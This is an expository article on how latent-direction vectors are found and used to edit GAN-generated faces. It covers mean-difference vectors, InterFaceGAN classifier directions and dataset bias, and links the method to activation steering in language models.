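# Latent directions for editing generated faces, and how the idea led to activation steering in language models

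## Background: generators, latent codes and adding a vector

An image generator is a neural network that turns a list of numbers, called the latent code, into an image. A latent direction is a fixed vector that changes one property of the image when added to the code. For example, adding the right vector produces much the same face, but older, smiling, or turned to one side. Researchers have worked with such vectors since 2015, mostly on faces. They later applied the same operation to language models, adding a vector to the intermediate numbers the model computes.

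In face editing, the task is to change one attribute (a nameable property such as age, pose, smiling or eyeglasses) and leave everything else as it was. Many earlier systems needed a new network for this. *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing* (Shen, Gu and colleagues, 2019) lists their specially designed loss functions, extra attribute labels and unusual architectures. The images these systems produced were still far worse than those from the best general-purpose generators. Editing the latent code avoids these problems because the generator stays as trained and only its input changes.

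### Generators and latent codes

Most of the generators in the early work are generative adversarial networks, or GANs, which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced. Training a GAN takes two networks. The generator G takes a code z and outputs an image G(z). The discriminator D takes an image and outputs a number between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that the image came from the training set and not from G. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the pair to counterfeiters and police. The two networks share one score, which training pushes in opposite directions:

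min over G, max over D of  E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

Here x is a real image, z is a random code and E is an average. The first term is high when D gives real images a high probability of being real, and the second is high when D gives generated images a low one. Training alternates between small changes to D that raise the score and small changes to G that lower it. In the idealised case, with unlimited capacity, the process ends when generated images have the same distribution as real ones and D outputs ½ for every image. Training uses the derivative of D's output to work out which way to move G's weights. A human could also judge the images, but Ghojogh, Ghodsi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Generative Adversarial Networks and Adversarial Autoencoders* that a human's judgement can't be differentiated.

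In the face generators below, a code is a list of 512 random numbers, typically drawn from a Gaussian (normal) distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The set of all possible codes is the latent space. Nobody assigns meanings such as hair colour to the individual numbers, so any structure in the space comes from training. With this many dimensions, nearly all codes drawn from the Gaussian have a length close to √512, or about 22.6, which helps in judging how big an edit is.

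Nearby codes give similar images partly because G is a differentiable function, so a small enough change in z makes only a small change in the image. This is true even of an untrained network. During training, the discriminator receives images generated from codes all over the Gaussian, so a path through the well-populated part of the space should also pass through believable images. Goodfellow and colleagues gave an early demonstration with handwritten digits, in which moving in a straight line from one code to another turned a 1 into a 5.

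Smoothness does not guarantee that an "older" vector exists, though. It doesn't determine which features change along a path, and a feature absent at both ends can appear in the middle. People had to experiment to find out whether moving in a straight line through the space could age a face, and whether the same direction worked for every face.

A GAN also has a gap that matters for editing photographs: it goes from code to image and has no route back. The variational autoencoder, which Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced, has one. It consists of an encoder and a decoder that train together. Given an image x, the encoder outputs a Gaussian distribution over the codes that might have produced it, and the decoder turns a code drawn from that distribution back into an image. Training maximises

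E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

where the first term rewards an accurate reconstruction. The second is a penalty that grows as the encoder's distribution q(z|x) drifts away from the standard Gaussian p(z); KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. So anyone with a folder of photographs can get their codes by running the encoder. The price, at least in the period when this work began, was sharpness. Karras, Aila and colleagues (2017), in *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation*, summed up the field by saying that variational autoencoders were easy to train but tended to blur, while GANs were sharp and unstable. With a GAN, finding the code for a given photograph is a problem of its own, called inversion.

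### ProgressiveGAN and StyleGAN

Most of the face-editing results use two GANs, both from the chip company NVIDIA. Karras, Aila and colleagues introduced the first, ProgressiveGAN or PGGAN, in a 2017 paper. The name refers to its training, which starts with tiny images and gradually adds the high-resolution layers. The code enters only at the first layer, which turns its 512 numbers into a grid of 4 × 4 positions. Further layers repeatedly double the resolution until the image measures 1024 × 1024 pixels. Everything about the face, from the angle of the head to the colour of the eyes, therefore has to pass through the first layer.

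StyleGAN changed the entrance. Karras, Laine and Aila (2018), in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, start image synthesis from a constant 4 × 4 grid that is the same for every picture, and bring in the code by another path:

1. A random Gaussian code z, from the space now called Z, goes through a mapping network of eight layers. Out comes a second code w, also of 512 numbers, in a space called W.
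2. At each of the 18 layers of the image-making network, a learned linear formula turns w into a "style": one scale and one offset for every feature map, a feature map being the grid of values that one filter in the layer produces.
3. The layer normalises each feature map xᵢ and applies the style: scaleᵢ · (xᵢ − mean) / (standard deviation) + offsetᵢ.
4. Random noise, added separately at each layer, supplies detail that nobody needs to control, such as where individual hairs fall.

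The normalisation in step 3 removes the scale and offset that the previous style imposed, so each style controls one layer's computation before the next style replaces it. This also allows crude control over the image. When Karras and colleagues took the styles for the coarsest layers from one face and the rest from a second, the result had the pose, face shape and eyeglasses of the first face and the colouring of the second. Styles for the finest layers carried over mainly the colour scheme and fine texture.

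Normally all 18 layers receive the same w, but an editor can supply a different w to each layer, which makes a code of 18 × 512 numbers. The space of these codes is called W+. Using a different w for each layer helps most in matching a real photograph. Mishra, Mehta and colleagues (2022) used codes of this shape in *Face editing with GAN's*, in their experiments with StyleGAN's successor, StyleGAN2.

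Karras and colleagues justify W by pointing to gaps in the training data. Suppose the training photographs include no long-haired men. Random draws from Z must then almost never produce one, but the Gaussian distribution of Z has no matching gap. The mapping from Z to images therefore has to bend so that the missing combination disappears, and a straight line in Z then changes several attributes at once. So an edit aimed at one attribute also changes another, which is called entanglement. W has no prescribed distribution, so the mapping network can undo much of the bending.

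### Training photographs and attribute labels

Both generators were trained on photographs of faces, which limit the faces they can generate. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2014) introduced CelebA, a collection of celebrity pictures, in *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild*. According to *A Survey of Deep Facial Attribute Analysis* (2018), it holds 202,599 images of 10,177 people, each with 40 yes-or-no labels and the positions of five facial landmarks. For PGGAN, Karras and colleagues cleaned up all the images, ranked them by quality and kept the best 30,000, at 1024 × 1024 pixels, as CelebA-HQ. For StyleGAN they collected FFHQ (Flickr-Faces-HQ), 70,000 pictures from Flickr with a much wider range of ages, ethnicities, backgrounds and accessories. They note that it inherits Flickr's biases.

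The generators are trained without the 40 labels. To label the codes, a researcher trains an ordinary image classifier on CelebA, generates many faces from random codes, and uses the classifier to mark each face as smiling or not, old or young. Each code gets the labels of its face, and the researcher can then search for a direction. "Smiling" here therefore means whatever a classifier trained on CelebA's labels marks as smiling.

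### Linear classifiers and the perpendicular vector

One way to get a direction from labelled codes is to fit a linear classifier, which separates two groups of points with a flat boundary. The boundary is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and a hyperplane in 512.

In a simplified example, each code has two components, and the generator draws glasses whenever 0.6z₁ + 0.8z₂ is above zero. The line where this sum equals zero separates codes for faces with glasses from codes for faces without them. The vector n = (0.6, 0.8) is perpendicular to this boundary and has length 1. At z = (−1, 0.5), the sum is −0.2, so the face has no glasses. Adding n gives (−0.4, 1.3), which raises the sum to 0.8, and the glasses appear. The vector (−0.8, 0.6) has the same length but runs along the boundary, so adding it to z any number of times leaves the sum at −0.2. Moving along n is the shortest way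 across the boundary, and each unit of movement raises the sum by one.

In practice the rule isn't known in advance, so the classifier estimates the boundary from examples. It often does this with a support vector machine (SVM), which places the boundary to leave the widest possible gap between the two groups. Mishra and colleagues use the same glasses example to describe the method of finding the plane, taking its normal and moving the code along it. The best-known version is InterFaceGAN, by Shen and colleagues.

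Karras and colleagues tested StyleGAN by measuring how well flat boundaries fit its latent space. They generated 200,000 faces, labelled them with 40 classifiers (one for each CelebA attribute) and discarded the half with the least certain labels. For each attribute, they used an SVM to fit a flat boundary, then calculated how much uncertainty about the label remains when you know which side a code lies on. Their score combines the results for all 40 attributes, and a perfect score is 1. A traditional generator of the PGGAN type scored 10.78 in Z, while StyleGAN scored 3.79 in W.

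The mapping network seems to account for a good part of the improvement, since adding one to the traditional generator lowered its score to 6.52 in W (and raised it to 170.29 in Z, which had become badly tangled). The second test in the same paper gives W less support. It adds up how much the image visibly changes along a path between two codes, and an early version of StyleGAN, with W but without the noise inputs, did slightly worse than the traditional generator (446 against 412). The figure fell to about 200 only when the noise inputs were added. Flat boundaries do fit better in W, but the claim that W is smoother than Z applies to the whole design, not to the mapping network alone.

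### The same addition in a language model

Language models generate text, usually with an architecture called the transformer. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each token position. At each layer, it computes an update to each vector, partly from the vectors at other positions, and adds the update to the vector. The running total at a position is called the residual stream, and after the last layer the model converts it into probabilities for the next token. A network's activations are the numbers it computes at its inner layers for a given input. Because each layer adds its update to the residual stream, a researcher can add another vector at some layer, and the later layers will process it along with the rest. This is called activation steering, and the added vector is called a steering vector.

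Both halves of the subject therefore rest on one line of arithmetic:

h → h + αv

For an image generator, h is a latent code in Z, W or W+, and v is a latent direction. For a language model, h is an activation, usually the residual stream at a chosen layer, and v is a steering vector. The multiplier α is the edit strength, often written as c in papers on language models. A negative α reverses the edit, so a direction that makes a face look older would make it look younger.

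Adding v is trivial, and nearly all the difficulty lies in choosing it. Karras and colleagues, for example, averaged W to get a "mean" face, then reflected a face's code through that average. The result was a kind of anti-face, in which viewpoint, glasses, age, colouring, hair length and often gender had flipped together. Moving a code along an arbitrary line through latent space changes many recognisable features of the face at once.

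Earlier work on words gave a reason to expect better. Some language-processing systems represent each word as a vector, learned by predicting which words occur near which others. In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013), Mikolov and colleagues recount a finding they call somewhat surprising, that subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result whose nearest word vector is "queen". *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013) has another example, in which "Madrid" minus "Spain" plus "France" is closest to "Paris". In the notation above, h is "king", v is "woman" minus "man", and α is 1. The gender direction came from training on plain text, without anyone building it in. Shen and colleagues credit Alec Radford and his co-authors with first observing the same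 arithmetic in the latent space of a GAN.

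## Finding a direction by averaging labelled examples

To find a latent direction by averaging, you need two sets of images, one with the attribute and one without it. You run every image through an encoder, average the codes within each set, and subtract:

v = (mean code with the attribute) − (mean code without it)

The mean-difference vector is the average latent code of the faces with an attribute minus the average for the faces without it. Its length is useful because an edit strength of α = 1 moves a face by the average gap between the two sets. The method needs no training beyond that of the original encoder and generator, so finding a vector for a new attribute requires only one pass over the labelled images.

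A code reflects hair, pose, lighting and everything else about a face as well as its smile. If the smiling and non-smiling sets have the same mix of hair, poses and lighting, the average contributions of those features are equal and cancel in the subtraction. If the sets also differ in some other way, that difference stays in v.

### Arithmetic with three faces per concept

Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, tried the word arithmetic on the codes of DCGAN, a GAN they had trained on about 350,000 faces cropped from web photographs, without attribute labels. They didn't need an encoder because they worked with generated faces, whose codes they already had. For each visual concept, they took a few faces that showed it, then added and subtracted the codes. For example, starting with smiling women,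 subtracting neutral-faced women and adding neutral-faced men should produce a smiling man.

Results were unstable when Radford and colleagues used one face per concept. When they averaged the codes of three faces for each concept, the generator consistently produced faces that fitted the arithmetic. Part of the reason is surely that one smiling woman also has a particular haircut and tilt of the head, and averaging dilutes both.

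The length of the resulting vector probably matters too, although the paper doesn't discuss it. If a, b and c are independent random codes, each component of a − b + c has three times the variance it has in a single code. The result therefore lies about √3 (1.7) times as far from the centre of the space as the codes used in training. Averaging three codes per concept divides the variance by three, which brings the result back to the usual distance.

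They also generated eight more faces by adding a little random noise to the resulting code. The same arithmetic on raw pixels produced noisy, overlapping images because the faces didn't line up.

Their pose edit is closer to what later papers do. They made a "turn" vector from four averaged samples of faces looking left and looking right, and moving random codes along it reliably turned the head. The same vector works on faces that were not used to make it, as face editing requires. The evidence for all of this is a set of pictures, with no count of how often the arithmetic failed.

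### Averages over a whole dataset

Choosing faces by eye is impractical for CelebA's 40 attributes, and a plain GAN can't encode the labelled photographs. In *Autoencoding beyond pixels using a learned similarity metric* (2015), Larsen, Sønderby and colleagues added an encoder by joining a variational autoencoder to a GAN, with the autoencoder's decoder also serving as the GAN's generator. Training compares a photograph with its reconstruction using features from one of the discriminator's layers instead of individual pixels. This avoids much of the usual blur, so the model's 64 × 64 pixel pictures are fairly sharp.

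They trained the model on CelebA images without the labels. After training, they encoded all the images and, for each attribute, took the mean code of the faces with it minus the mean code of the faces without it. They called the results visual attribute vectors. Adding the vector for bangs (a fringe) gave people one that matched the colour and texture of their own hair, rather than an average fringe.

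Larsen and colleagues also pointed out the method's main weakness. They expected problems with attributes that usually occur together, such as heavy makeup and lipstick. In their pictures, the vector for being a man was also associated with having a moustache, which they attributed to correlations in the dataset.

A good vector can be computed from far fewer than 200,000 images. *Deep Feature Consistent Variational Autoencoder* (Hou, Sun and colleagues, 2016) used 1,000 faces with eyeglasses and 1,000 without. A follow-up, *Improving Variational Autoencoder with Deep Feature Consistent and Generative Adversarial Training* (Hou, Sun and colleagues, 2019), used 2,000 of each for six attributes, including baldness and black hair. These numbers are enough because averaging cancels most of the variation unrelated to the attribute. For a 512-number Gaussian code, the difference between two random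 faces has a typical length of 32, all of it irrelevant to the attribute. Averaging 1,000 faces on each side shrinks this leftover to about 1, compared with a length of about 22.6 for a single code. More images can shrink it further, but they don't weaken correlations in the dataset, such as those involving makeup and lipstick.

### Mean differences in a classifier's features

The vectors so far come from models trained to generate faces. In *Deep Feature Interpolation for Image Content Changes*, Upchurch, Gardner and colleagues (2016) showed that an ordinary image classifier can also provide them. They used VGG-19, which was trained to recognise the objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They reasoned that such a network ends in a linear classifier, so its inner layers must arrange images so that flat boundaries can separate the classes. A straight line should then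 lead from one class to another.

Their method, Deep Feature Interpolation or DFI, has four steps:

1. Run the images with and without the attribute through VGG-19 and record the activations at three of its layers, joined into one long vector φ.
2. Average φ over each set and subtract, which gives the attribute vector w.
3. Compute φ(x) for the photograph x to be edited, and add αw.
4. Search for an image z whose own activations match the sum. A classifier can't draw, so this step starts from pixels and adjusts them by gradient descent to minimise ½‖φ(x) + αw − φ(z)‖², plus a penalty on abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels.

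Upchurch and colleagues noted that if the bearded faces happened to be older than the clean-shaven ones, w would age people as well as give them beards. So for each photograph, they computed the two averages from only the 100 most similar faces with the attribute and the 100 most similar without it, judging similarity by the number of matching labels such as age, race and hair colour. This makes w specific to each photograph, whereas Larsen's vector is the same for all of them.

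Using 100 neighbours is a compromise. With too few, the changed parts of the face didn't match the unchanged parts, while too many put faces turned left and faces turned right in the same average. Averaging good faces can produce a bad one, even in a space where moving in a straight line between faces usually works. In one test, which filled in a missing part of a face, using too many neighbours produced a nose with two tips.

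In a blind test, 136 online workers compared DFI with Larsen's model on 38 photographs and six attributes, choosing the picture that best showed the attribute while keeping the person recognisable. They preferred DFI by 12 to 1 overall. The ratio was lowest for ageing (4.6 to 1) and highest for eyeglasses (38 to 1). The result is striking because DFI's network never learned to generate images, but it doesn't show that DFI's vectors are better. Larsen's model compresses the whole face into a short code and rebuilds it, which loses some of the person's identity before any edit, while DFI keeps far more detail from the original photograph. The test used only photographs of men because the dataset had too few women.

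DFI also needs the faces to be aligned, because a moustache that appears in different places doesn't average into anything useful. The method can't rotate a head. It took 20 seconds to edit a 200 × 200 image and five minutes to edit a 1280 × 960 image, whereas a trained generator takes less than a second.

### Why removing a smile made faces more masculine

White (2016), in *Sampling Generative Networks*, computed a smile vector from CelebA using Larsen's method and built an online service that added or removed smiles in pictures. In users' pictures, removing a smile also made the face look more like a man's. White traced this to the dataset, in which women smile more often than men. The table shows White's breakdown of the CelebA faces, as percentages of the whole dataset, and the share of men in each row, calculated from those figures.

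| | Men | Women | Total | Men as a share of the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 17 | 31 | 48 | 35.4% |
| Not smiling | 25 | 27 | 52 | 48.1% |

By these figures 40.5% of the men smile and 53.4% of the women. (White's caption gives 42% and 58%, but those are the shares of men and women in the dataset.)

The size of the side effect follows from a simple model. Suppose that attributes add up in latent space, so that the code of a face is

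code = base + s·S + m·M + everything else

where s is 1 for a smiling face and 0 otherwise, m is 1 for a man and 0 for a woman, S is the true smile vector and M is the true male vector. Suppose also that everything else averages out. The mean code of the smiling faces is then base + S + 0.354M, because 35.4% of them are men. The mean code of the others is base + 0.481M. Subtracting gives

raw smile vector = S + (0.354 − 0.481)M = S − 0.127M

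Adding this vector to a face adds a smile and makes the face slightly more feminine. Subtracting it adds −S + 0.127M, which removes the smile and makes the face slightly more masculine, in line with what White saw. The raw male vector also includes some of the smile vector, with its sign reversed. It equals M − 0.130S because 40.5% of men smile, compared with 53.4% of women, so using it to make a face more masculine also removes a little of the smile.

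The side effect grows with the edit. Removing a smile at α = 2 adds a quarter of the male vector, which could well be enough to change how a face looks if its sex wasn't obvious.

To fix this, White balanced the data before averaging by replicating images until the two attributes were no longer correlated. Suppose you copy smiling men, non-smiling men and non-smiling women until each group is as large as the group of smiling women. Men now make up 50% of both rows, so the coefficient of M is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and the smile vector is S alone. In White's pictures, the masculine features disappear. Copying only changes how much each group counts in the average, so a weighted average would give the same result.

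Balancing in this way is equivalent to averaging two smile vectors, one computed from men only and the other from women only. Neither vector can include a difference between men and women, so the remedy doesn't depend on attributes combining additively. But if men's and women's smiles need different vectors, the balanced one is a compromise between them.

The same calculation works for any pair of attributes. The coefficient is the difference between the second attribute's share among faces with the first attribute and its share among faces without it. Smiling is much more strongly correlated with an open mouth than with sex. In White's figures, smiling faces make up 48 percentage points of the data, and 36 of those points have an open mouth (75%), against 12 of the 52 points of non-smiling faces (23%). The raw smile vector therefore contains 0.52 of the open-mouth vector, about four times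 the size of the male term. People do open their mouths when they smile, so this correlation isn't an accident of who was photographed. Balancing still works, and White used it to build separate vectors for smiling and for opening the mouth, which an editor can mix in any proportion.

However, balancing needs examples of every combination of attributes. To separate makeup from lipstick, you need people who wear heavy makeup and no lipstick. If the dataset has only a handful, copying them a thousand times makes the direction unstable, as Radford and colleagues found with single faces. Each further attribute doubles the number of groups to fill. Projection, another remedy, adjusts the finished vectors instead (see "Changing one attribute while keeping others fixed").

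Many later papers skipped the balancing. *Glow* (2018) introduced an invertible generator, which can run backwards to encode a photograph, and used the plain difference of averages on 30,000 CelebA-HQ faces. *Covering up bias in CelebA-like datasets with Markov blankets* (2019) describes the plain difference as the current procedure, then proposes a correction. *Entropy-Informed Weighting Channel Normalizing Flow for Deep Generative Models* (2024) still uses it to edit CelebA faces.

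### A blur vector from blurred copies

You can only balance an attribute that somebody has labelled. White faced this limit when trying to sharpen the output of a variational autoencoder. CelebA has a label for blurry photographs, so White used it to compute a blur vector and subtracted that vector from every code. The pictures became sharper, but also brighter. White's explanation was that CelebA's labellers tended to mark dark photographs as blurry, so the vector also encoded darkness. White could not balance brightness because CelebA has no label for it.

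White made the two sets artificially instead. He applied a blur filter to a large number of training photographs, encoded the originals and the blurred copies, and subtracted the two means. Both sets contain the same people, poses, expressions and lighting, so these cancel whether or not anyone has labelled them. Subtracting this synthetic vector reduced the blur without the brightening.

This is the cleanest version of the averaging method, but it only works for attributes that a program can add to an existing photograph. A blur filter is easy to write, but a filter that could add a realistic smile would make the smile vector unnecessary.

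### The vector as a classifier

Most of the evidence so far consists of before-and-after pictures. White proposed a numerical test, which takes the dot product of a face's code with the smile vector and classifies the face as smiling if the score is high enough. If the vector points from non-smiling faces towards smiling ones, smiling faces should score higher. Averaged over the 40 CelebA attributes, this rule was right 86% of the time with a variational autoencoder and 84% with a GAN that also had an encoder.

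Those figures should be compared with a baseline, because many of the attributes are rare. Rozsa, Günther and colleagues (2016) found in *Are Facial Attributes Adversarially Robust?* that always giving the more common answer for each attribute, without looking at the picture, is wrong 19.96% of the time on average. This baseline is therefore about 80% accurate, and White's vectors improve on it by 6 percentage points for the autoencoder and 4 for the GAN. Rozsa and colleagues also trained a separate network for each attribute, and these reached about 91%.

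The two models' averages, 86% and 84%, are close, but their scores on expressions differ much more. White's vectors scored 95% on double chins with both models, but this is one of the attributes on which blind guessing beat the best earlier system in Rozsa's comparison. Smiling is a fairer test because CelebA splits almost evenly on it, so guessing scores only 52%. The autoencoder's vector for smiling scored 87% and the GAN's scored 68%. For an open mouth, the scores were 78% and 67%. The GAN's encoder may record expressions less accurately, in which case the problem is in the codes rather than the averaging.

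Averaging seems to be almost as accurate as training a classifier. Hou and colleagues trained linear support vector machines on the codes from two versions of their 2016 autoencoder and got average accuracies of 86.95% and 88.73%, close to the 86% White got by averaging. The encoders were different, so this is only a rough comparison.

A vector can also score highly without being clean for editing. The unbalanced smile vector contains −0.127M, so it tends to give a woman a higher smile score than a man with the same expression. Because women in CelebA smile more often, this bias can make the classifier more accurate even though it spoils the edit.

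## Finding a direction with a classifier: InterFaceGAN

Larsen and White found their vectors by encoding labelled photographs and averaging the codes. PGGAN has no encoder, so Shen and colleagues labelled randomly generated faces and fitted a linear classifier to the faces' codes. They edited a face by moving its code along the classifier direction, the unit vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. They named the method InterFaceGAN, short for "interpreting face GANs". The journal version, *InterFaceGAN* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2020), added a fuller study of StyleGAN.

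### From 500,000 random codes to a unit vector

The procedure has five steps:

1. Train an attribute predictor on CelebA. Shen and colleagues used ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image classifier, and trained it to score smiling, age, gender and eyeglasses. It also locates five facial landmarks, from which they computed whether the head turns left or right.
2. Draw 500,000 random codes, generate a face from each, shrink the images from 1024 × 1024 to 224 × 224 pixels, and run the predictor on them.
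3. For each attribute, sort the faces by score. Keep the codes of the 10,000 highest and the 10,000 lowest, and set aside the other 480,000.
4. Train a linear support vector machine (SVM) on 70% of the kept codes, which is 14,000, and hold back the remaining 6,000 for testing.
5. Divide the SVM's weight vector by its length to get the unit vector n.

The sample is large partly because PGGAN rarely generates faces with glasses. Shen and colleagues kept only the extremes because the predictor makes mistakes on ambiguous faces, such as middle-aged ones when the attribute is age. They kept only 4% of the faces, whereas Karras and colleagues discarded just the less certain half in their test.

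An SVM uses the examples differently from an average. With labels t = 1 for faces with the attribute and t = −1 for faces without it, training chooses weights w and an offset b that keep the total of

max(0, 1 − t(wᵀz + b))

small, along with a penalty on the length of w. The expression wᵀz multiplies the two vectors component by component and adds up the results. Codes well on the correct side of the boundary contribute zero to the total, so the faces that are hardest to separate determine where the boundary goes. In a mean difference, every face counts equally.

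In the journal version, Shen and colleagues note that including the offset b hardly changed the direction and that its fitted value was small. They attribute this to the extremes being easy to separate. Editing a face requires only the direction, so the offset isn't used.

### A score that rises in a straight line

Shen and colleagues describe the relation between a code and an attribute with one equation:

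f(g(z)) = λnᵀz

Here g is the generator, f is the score for the attribute, and λ is a positive number. The quantity nᵀz is the distance from the boundary, with a positive sign on the side where faces have the attribute and a negative sign on the other. Because n has length 1, adding αn to the code raises this distance by α, and so

f(g(z + αn)) = f(g(z)) + λα

An edit of the same strength should therefore change every face's score by the same amount.

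This is a strong assumption. If it holds for age, two faces with the same nᵀz must look equally old, however else their codes differ. A step of a given size along n must also add as much age to a child's face as to a pensioner's. And since the boundary passes through the centre of the latent space, half of all random codes must produce faces on the young side and half on the old side.

That last consequence is clearly wrong for eyeglasses, which Shen and colleagues describe as really rare in PGGAN's faces. Adding an offset to the equation would fix this without changing n. If f is a probability, the straight line also can't continue indefinitely, because a probability can't rise above 1.

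Shen and colleagues assume that each yes-or-no attribute has a hyperplane as its boundary. They observe that images change gradually along a straight line between two codes, and reason that the line has a direction, which defines a hyperplane. But gradual change doesn't imply a flat boundary. Suppose a generator drew glasses whenever z₁² + z₂² was greater than 4. Images could still change gradually along every line, but the boundary would be a circle in the first two components, and no single vector would add glasses to every face. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether real attributes have flat boundaries.

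### Accuracy on extreme faces and on the rest

Shen and colleagues tested the PGGAN boundaries on the 6,000 held-out extremes and on the 480,000 faces they had set aside. The table gives the percentage of codes on the correct side.

| Attribute | Held-out extremes | Other 480,000 faces |
|---|---|---|
| Pose | 100.0 | 90.3 |
| Smile | 96.9 | 78.5 |
| Age | 97.9 | 75.3 |
| Gender | 98.7 | 84.2 |
| Eyeglasses | 95.6 | 80.1 |

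The first column measures how well a flat boundary separates very old faces from very young ones, or broad smiles from none. It is weak evidence about ordinary faces, because the held-out set was selected the same way as the training set. Shen and colleagues conclude from the two columns that a hyperplane separates the data well. The results strongly support this for extreme faces, but the age boundary misclassifies one ordinary face in four.

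A rough calculation, which is not in either paper, shows how much of the gap selection alone could produce. Suppose the age score is partly linear and partly something else:

score = ρ · nᵀz + √(1 − ρ²) · e

Here e is an independent standard normal variable that stands for curved boundaries, predictor errors and anything else the direction doesn't capture. If a face counts as old when its score is above zero, the boundary classifies a fraction ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π of all faces correctly. With ρ = 0.73, it gets about 75% of the middle 480,000 right and about 99% of the extremes, close to the reported 75.3% and 97.9%. The same imperfect direction does better on the extremes because a face in the top 2% has such a high score that its nᵀz is almost certainly positive, even when much of the score comes from e.

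In this simple model, the direction accounts for ρ², or about 53%, of the variation in the age score. The equivalent figure for pose is about 92%, so a single vector seems to describe head turning much better than ageing. We can't tell from this model how much of the remaining variation comes from the predictor's mistakes and how much from real curvature in the latent space.

If fewer than one face in five wears glasses, always answering "no glasses" would be more accurate than the boundary, which scored 80.1%. The test must also label faces with middling scores. In a copy of the InterFaceGAN code on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and code, a face counts as positive if its score is at least halfway between the lowest and highest in the sample. The SVM was trained on equal numbers of faces with and without glasses, so its boundary probably lies too far towards the faces without them.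 If so, it would misclassify many of those faces even if n pointed in exactly the right direction. Low accuracy on a rare attribute may therefore reflect the position of the boundary, which editing doesn't use.

For StyleGAN, Shen and colleagues fitted boundaries in both Z and W. The boundaries in both spaces separated the extremes well, but on the remaining faces, those in W were much more accurate than those in Z. This agrees with the separability scores from Karras and colleagues. Shen and colleagues suggest that inaccurate predictions on ambiguous faces may explain the weak results in Z. Those predictions are the labels for both the z and the w of each face, so errors in them would lower accuracy in both spaces and can't be the main reason for the difference.

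Their other explanation, that W doesn't have to follow Z's Gaussian distribution, is more convincing. W also separated faces better than PGGAN's Z did, but the two models differ in their training photographs (CelebA-HQ for PGGAN, FFHQ for StyleGAN) as well as their architecture.

### Movement along the direction

A direction that classifies faces well might not edit them well, so Shen and colleagues also moved codes along each n and looked at the resulting faces. In their pictures, all five attributes changed in both directions. The pose SVM had learned only whether a head turned left or right, but moving along its n turned the head gradually through the angles in between. It also produced near-profile views, which were rare in the training photographs. Likewise, the glasses vector put glasses on many faces, even though glasses are rare in the data.

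They also generated images from the far ends of each direction, using n and −n as codes. This is equivalent to an infinitely large edit. Karras and colleagues describe the input space as normalised, meaning that only a code's direction matters. As α grows, z + αn points more and more nearly along n, whatever face it started from. The images from the two ends clearly differed in the intended attribute, but they can't retain any trace of the original person (see "Applying an edit: how far to move and at which layer", which also covers the tests of individual layers and of identity).

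In the journal version, Shen and colleagues tested the directions by editing 2,000 generated faces and scoring them again. In W, the score for the intended attribute rose by 0.41 for eyeglasses, 0.45 for gender, 0.50 for smiling, 0.51 for pose and 0.54 for age. The scores seem to come from the same predictor that supplied the training labels, so the test could miss the predictor's own errors. If the predictor scored faces as old because they had grey hair, the SVM would learn a grey-hair direction, and adding grey hair would then raise the age score.

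The same procedure also worked for image quality, which isn't a feature of the face. PGGAN sometimes generates images with obvious defects. Shen and colleagues labelled 4,000 of these by hand and trained a linear SVM to find a quality boundary. When they moved the codes of defective images towards the good side, the defects gradually disappeared in their examples. This surprised them because the generator had received no quality labels.

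The quality direction also suggests that many of the defective codes lie on one side of the latent space, since no single vector would lead away from all of them if they came equally from every edge. Karras and colleagues improved StyleGAN's average image quality differently, by pulling each w towards the average of W, which also makes the faces less varied. The quality vector shifts every code in the same direction rather than towards an average face. The examples don't show how often this edit fails or whether it also removes unusual but correct features.

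InterFaceGAN can use hand labels instead of a predictor's, which makes it more flexible because people can label any attribute they can recognise, but labelling by hand is slow. According to the journal version, the method is limited in which attributes it can find because it needs suitable classifiers, and because some attributes are poorly defined or have not been annotated.

### Property 2 holds for every direction

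InterFaceGAN comes with a theorem, which Shen and colleagues call Property 2. For a unit vector n and a code z from the d-dimensional standard Gaussian,

P(|nᵀz| ≤ 2α√(d/(d − 2))) ≥ (1 − 3e^(−cd)) (1 − (2/α)e^(−α²/2))

for any α ≥ 1 and d ≥ 4, where c is an unspecified positive constant. In this formula, α is only a parameter of the bound, not an edit strength. The theorem implies that most codes lie close to the hyperplane perpendicular to n. Shen and colleagues conclude that a linear subspace can therefore model the attribute.

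The theorem is true, but it is no evidence for that conclusion. Each component of z is an independent normal variable with mean 0 and variance 1. The sum nᵀz is therefore also normal, with mean 0 and variance

n₁² + n₂² + … + n_d² = 1

for every unit vector. Nothing in this calculation refers to faces. Anyone could draw 512 random numbers, divide them by their length and call the result the "honesty" direction. Random codes would lie just as close to its boundary as they do to the boundary for age. Property 2 would even hold for an untrained generator that produces only noise.

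The accuracy test distinguishes a useful direction from a random one. In 512 dimensions, a random vector is almost perpendicular to any given n, so it would classify an evenly divided attribute correctly only slightly more than half the time. The 90.3% accuracy for pose is therefore evidence that the direction is related to pose.

There is also a mismatch between the theorem and a number attached to it. Shen and colleagues state that for d = 512, the probability of a code lying more than 5 units from the boundary is below one in a million. To apply their bound at that distance, set 2α√(512/510) = 5, which gives α ≈ 2.495. The second factor is then

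1 − (2/2.495)e^(−2.495²/2) ≈ 0.964

and the first factor can only lower it. The theorem therefore guarantees that about 96% of codes lie within 5 units, which leaves room for one exception in 28. It would need a distance of about 10.2 to guarantee one in a million.

The paper's number is still correct, because the exact probability that a standard normal variable lies more than 5 units from zero is about 0.57 in a million. The bound is loose because the proof allows for codes up to twice the typical length of √d, which doubles the required distance.

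The exact distribution is still useful for judging the size of an edit in Z. Since nᵀz has a standard deviation of 1 for every unit vector n, an edit of α = 1 moves a code by one standard deviation of the population. About 99.7% of random codes lie within 3 units of the boundary, so a code 6 units away is far outside what the generator normally receives. These figures don't apply to W, whose distribution isn't Gaussian.

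### When averaging gives the same vector
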